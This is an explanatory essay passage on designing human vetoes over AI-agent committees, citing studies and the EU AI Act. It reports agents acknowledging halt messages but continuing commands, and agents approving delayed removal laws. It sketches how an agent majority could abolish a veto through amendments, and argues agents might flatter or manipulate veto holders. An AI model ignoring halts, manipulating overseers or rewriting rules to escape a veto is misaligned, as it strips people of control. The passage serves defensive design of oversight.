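A veto only works if something stops the release. One option is to tell the agents about the veto and rely on them to comply. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, measured how often agents comply.

The agents had a harmless task, such as checking how much disk space was free on a server. In one test, when the agent connected, the server displayed a notice prohibiting automated access and asking AI agents to disconnect. In another, the agent had run one or two commands of a longer check when it received a message to halt and issue no more commands.

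| Model | Withdrew when told not to start | Stopped when told to halt midway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 (75%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 (100%) | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 (55%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of 3 | Not tested |

Llama has only three results because it failed to register the notice in the other 17 trials. In a repeat of the midway test, GPT-4o-mini again did not stop in any of 20 trials. Gemini was the least compliant of the four main models at the start but stopped in most midway trials, so a model's compliance at one stage does not reliably predict its compliance at the other.

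Agents sometimes ignored a halt that they had noticed. None of the OpenAI agents mentioned the halt when it appeared at the end of a command's output. All 20 acknowledged it when it appeared as a message in the conversation, but none stopped. They typically finished the check and then reported that someone had asked them to halt. Continuing did no harm when the remaining commands only read information, but during a release the next command may be irreversible.

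Instructions from a principal can also weaken a signal. In a smaller test, GPT-4o withdrew in all five trials when it had only the task and the server's notice. When its instructions also said that the owner had authorised the check, it went ahead in four of five. Going ahead may be right if the owner really has authorised the check, but an agent on the committee might also treat its principal's approval as overriding a veto.

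Munirathinam then tested software that watched the results of an agent's commands and ended the agent's run as soon as a halt appeared. It stopped all 120 runs, compared with 28 of 120, or 23%, when the agents had to stop themselves. The perfect score is partly true by definition, since the software gives the agent no chance to continue, but the test does show that the software worked with six different models. It also raised no false alarms in 60 runs without a halt.

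These are small tests on simple tasks, and the models in the table date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may comply more or less often. But compliance varies enough between models that a committee with agents from several developers shouldn't rely on a veto that depends on the agents' cooperation.

### Enforcement where the release happens

The committee should enforce the veto in the software that publishes the release, and the agents should have no other way to publish it. Before acting, that software could make four checks:

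1. The proposal has enough valid "yes" votes.
2. The holder received the proposal, and the time for a veto has ended.
3. No holder has a valid veto in force.
4. The version about to go out is identical to the one the committee considered.

It should repeat the third check immediately before any step it can't reverse. The fourth check prevents an agent from getting approval for a harmless version and then publishing a different one.

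Putting the check in the release system also matters because the software company may not control all the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call a system governed if one organisation controls how all its agents are configured and deployed. Such an organisation could build a stop into every agent. If outside companies run the committee's six agents, the software company can't do that, but it still controls its own release system.

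Perez warns that stopping an activity at one point can leave it running at another, so stopping one system may not be enough if the agents have already started work elsewhere. He also reports an analysis of 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, roughly 80% of which involved no stop. Where a stop would have been possible, what was missing was mostly the technical means in incidents involving AI agents, and mostly the legal authority in those involving economic or informational harm. Two language models classified the incidents, so the figures are approximate, but they suggest that naming a veto holder without giving that person a working control would often fail.

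### How a majority can abolish the veto

Suppose the committee decides everything by simple majority, including changes to its own rules, and the four people hold a veto over releases only. The agents propose deleting the veto clause. The people vote against the amendment, but it passes by 6 to 4, and they can't veto it because it isn't a release. The agents then propose the release, which also passes by 6 to 4, so the veto has delayed them by only one vote.

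Requiring two thirds of all members for amendments doesn't protect the veto if a simple majority can admit new members. The six agents first vote to admit two more agents. They then hold eight of twelve votes, which is the two thirds they need to delete the veto clause. After deleting it, they pass the release by 8 to 4. No agent breaks a rule, and the process takes three rounds of voting instead of two.

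Agents could also leave the clause in place and change another rule on which it depends:

| Rule that a majority can change | How agents could defeat the veto |
|---|---|
| Threshold for amendments | Lower it to a simple majority, then delete the clause |
| List of holders and substitutes | Replace the people with agents |
| Definition of a release | Exclude the kind of update they want |
| Time allowed for a veto | Cut it to one minute |
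| Meaning of silence | Change it from refusal to consent |
| Control of the release software | Transfer it to an agent |

The veto therefore has to cover changes to all these rules. It must also cover changes to the provision that protects them, or the agents could delete that provision and then the veto clause. Changes to the software must be covered too, since anyone who can edit its check for a veto can abolish the veto without a vote.

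The company could instead put these rules in a document that the committee has no power to change, such as a policy set by its board of directors. This is simpler than protecting the rules fully by veto, which would let holders block their own replacement forever. A board of people could remove a holder who abuses the power. If the board also let agents vote, the agents could outvote the people there too.

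### What agents did when they could rewrite the rules

GovSim-SelfGovern is a simulation in which agents have similar powers over their own group. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave five agents a shared fishery for up to twelve rounds. Agents could write laws as short computer programs, including laws that removed members. Software tested each proposed law and showed voters a preview of its effects, and the law took effect if a majority voted for it.

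Each agent needed seven units of fish per round, and an agent that ran out of savings left the game permanently. In the plentiful version, 75% of groups that could make laws finished without losing anyone to starvation, compared with 52.5% of groups that could not, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the harshest version, the fishery eventually yielded only 28 units a round, enough for four agents, and lawmaking made almost no difference.

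Agents often proposed removing members but seldom passed such laws. Of 2,171 proposals, 16.9% were laws whose preview named an agent that would be removed, and only 1.6% of these passed. Another 4.5% were laws that would remove a member only if some later condition was met, so the preview showed no removal. These passed more often, at 7.1%.

Rehm tested the difference directly by giving eight models versions of the same law. Individual voters approved the law 8.3% of the time when the preview named the agent that would be removed immediately, and 54.7% of the time when the removal would come later and the preview named nobody. If five voters decided independently at those rates, the first version would win a majority about 0.5% of the time and the second about 59%. Agents that share a model don't decide independently, so the gap between outcomes could be smaller.

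With the usual summary, two thirds of the voters' explanations for votes on the delayed version mentioned the removal, so they hadn't simply missed it. Showing them the program instead of a summary lowered approval of both versions but didn't eliminate the difference between them. Adding a sentence that named the future victim reduced approval from 54.7% to 32.6%, still far above 8.3%.

Agents might therefore resist an amendment that ends a named person's veto today more than one under which all vetoes lapse after the twentieth release. The committee could require a preview that lists every holder who might lose the veto, now or later. Rehm's results suggest that a preview would help only partly. Losing a veto is also less serious than leaving the game, so agents may be less reluctant to approve it.

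Their reluctance was also easy to change. Adding one sentence about duty to the community raised agents' approval of their own removal to 91% when fish were scarcest, while a sentence about self-interest kept it at 2.5%. Telling voters that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a warning reduced approval of removing another agent by 28 percentage points, compared with only 10 points for telling them that the agent would not survive. Written procedures may so restrain agents somewhat, but whoever writes the agents' instructions could weaken that restraint.

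The simulation had no human members and no veto. Rehm lists constitutional amendment and other voting thresholds as untested. One version let a single agent enact laws without a majority, which is nearly the opposite of a veto. The study shows that agents will draft laws against other members and sometimes pass them, but not how often they would vote to abolish a person's veto.

### Delay and overload

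A veto slows down decisions that agents could make in seconds. The committee can avoid this for most decisions by leaving them outside the veto. The rest must wait while a person judges them, which is acceptable only if the status quo is tolerable in the meantime. When it isn't, as with a security flaw that attackers are already exploiting, an emergency release that soon expires is better than a long wait.

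Overload is harder to deal with, because agents can write proposals faster than people can read them. Suppose a veto holder can properly review ten proposals a day and the agents submit sixty. If silence means consent, fifty a day pass without review. If silence means refusal, the backlog grows by fifty a day, and the holder will be tempted to approve proposals in bulk.

The committee should limit submissions to the number the veto holders can review. It should divide that limit among principals rather than agents, or an operator could gain more places in the queue by starting copies of an agent. Adding holders increases the number of proposals they can review only if they divide the work. If every holder reads every proposal, extra holders can cover for absences but don't increase capacity.

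Holders could ask an agent to summarise the proposals, but the summary might leave out the flaw that would have led to a veto. It would be safer for holders to read the original test results for the few decisions that matter most, and to check a random sample of the summaries against the full documents.

### Mistaken and abusive vetoes

A veto holder may misread the evidence, block a release to protect a rival project or demand a favour for dropping an objection. Sahoo and colleagues would limit a veto to predefined triggers and combine it with collective decisions, a right of appeal and protection against retaliation. That protection matters even on a small committee, because a holder who could lose a job for objecting is less free to use the veto.

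An appeal needs judges whom the agents can't outvote. If the committee hears it, the release passes by 6 to 4 and the veto only delays it. People outside the committee could hear the appeal instead, and the old version would stay in use until they decide. They would have the final say, so the veto would be only as independent as they are. A deadline for their decision would stop a weak objection from blocking a release indefinitely.

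Perez describes a real stop that raised these questions. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but published no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known. It trained a filter that blocked the method, then restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

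The government was not a member of a voting committee, and the public evidence doesn't show whether the stop was justified. But the order had wider effects than its wording required, because the company had no way to apply it narrowly. A committee can reduce both problems by requiring a written reason for each veto, building ways to stop part of a system, and stating what evidence would allow the release to resume. The reason shouldn't have to be public if publishing it would reveal an unfixed security flaw.

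### Influence over the holder

A reserved veto gives agents that want a release a reason to influence the veto holder. They might flatter the holder, select favourable evidence or make themselves so useful that the holder is reluctant to refuse them. They might also impersonate the holder, which requires different safeguards.

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even an agent with benevolent goals can have this incentive. If the agent regards its goal as settled, a person's power to override the agent lowers the chance of achieving that goal, so the agent benefits from making an override less likely. A goal of protecting people's welfare would rule out killing the veto holders, but not necessarily managing them so that they never object.

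Clark adds that manipulating veto holders does the least damage to an agent's goal when there are few of them. Suppose the goal adds up the welfare of 1,000 people, one of whom holds the veto. Manipulating that person might harm them, but their welfare is only about a thousandth of the total. If the agent expects to gain much more by avoiding a veto, its goal gives it little reason not to manipulate them.

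This argument is theoretical, and it doesn't apply to agents that are uncertain about their goals and see an override as useful correction. Such agents prefer to defer under certain conditions, one of which is that the humans are reasonably rational. Clark acknowledges that nobody has established how common agents with settled goals are. The argument also doesn't show how strongly any actual model would respond to the incentive it identifies.

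The committee can make veto holders harder to influence by appointing several and not announcing in advance which of them will review a release. If any one of the four can veto a release, an agent has to win over all four to prevent a veto. But an agent that wants to block a release needs to persuade only one. Holders should also receive some of their evidence from people or tests that the agents don't control, and the committee should keep a record of agents' private messages to holders.

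### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some human control over AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's summary, these include certain systems used in employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The law could well cover agents that vote on which job applicants to reject, though it might not cover a committee that approves ordinary software releases.

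The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text of the provision on human oversight, says that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The company that supplies the system has to enable the people assigned to oversee it to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- They can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
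- They can intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

They must also be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so a missing response counts as a refusal. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.

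These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first two dates below and kept the third, which was already in the original Act:

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market or in service | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

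Other high-risk systems on the market or in service before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For machinery, the Commission is due to write the Act's requirements into the separate machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

Article 14 doesn't mention votes, quotas or vetoes among agents. If six agents and four people voted on job applicants by simple majority, one vote in ten would hardly give a person assigned to oversee the system the power to override it. A separate right to reverse the result would fit the text much better, though no court appears to have ruled on such a case.

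The text also leaves most of the design to the companies involved. Perez points out that it doesn't specify who may stop a system and when, what counts as a safe state, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. He surveyed forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea, and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none fully set out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, and when operation may resume.
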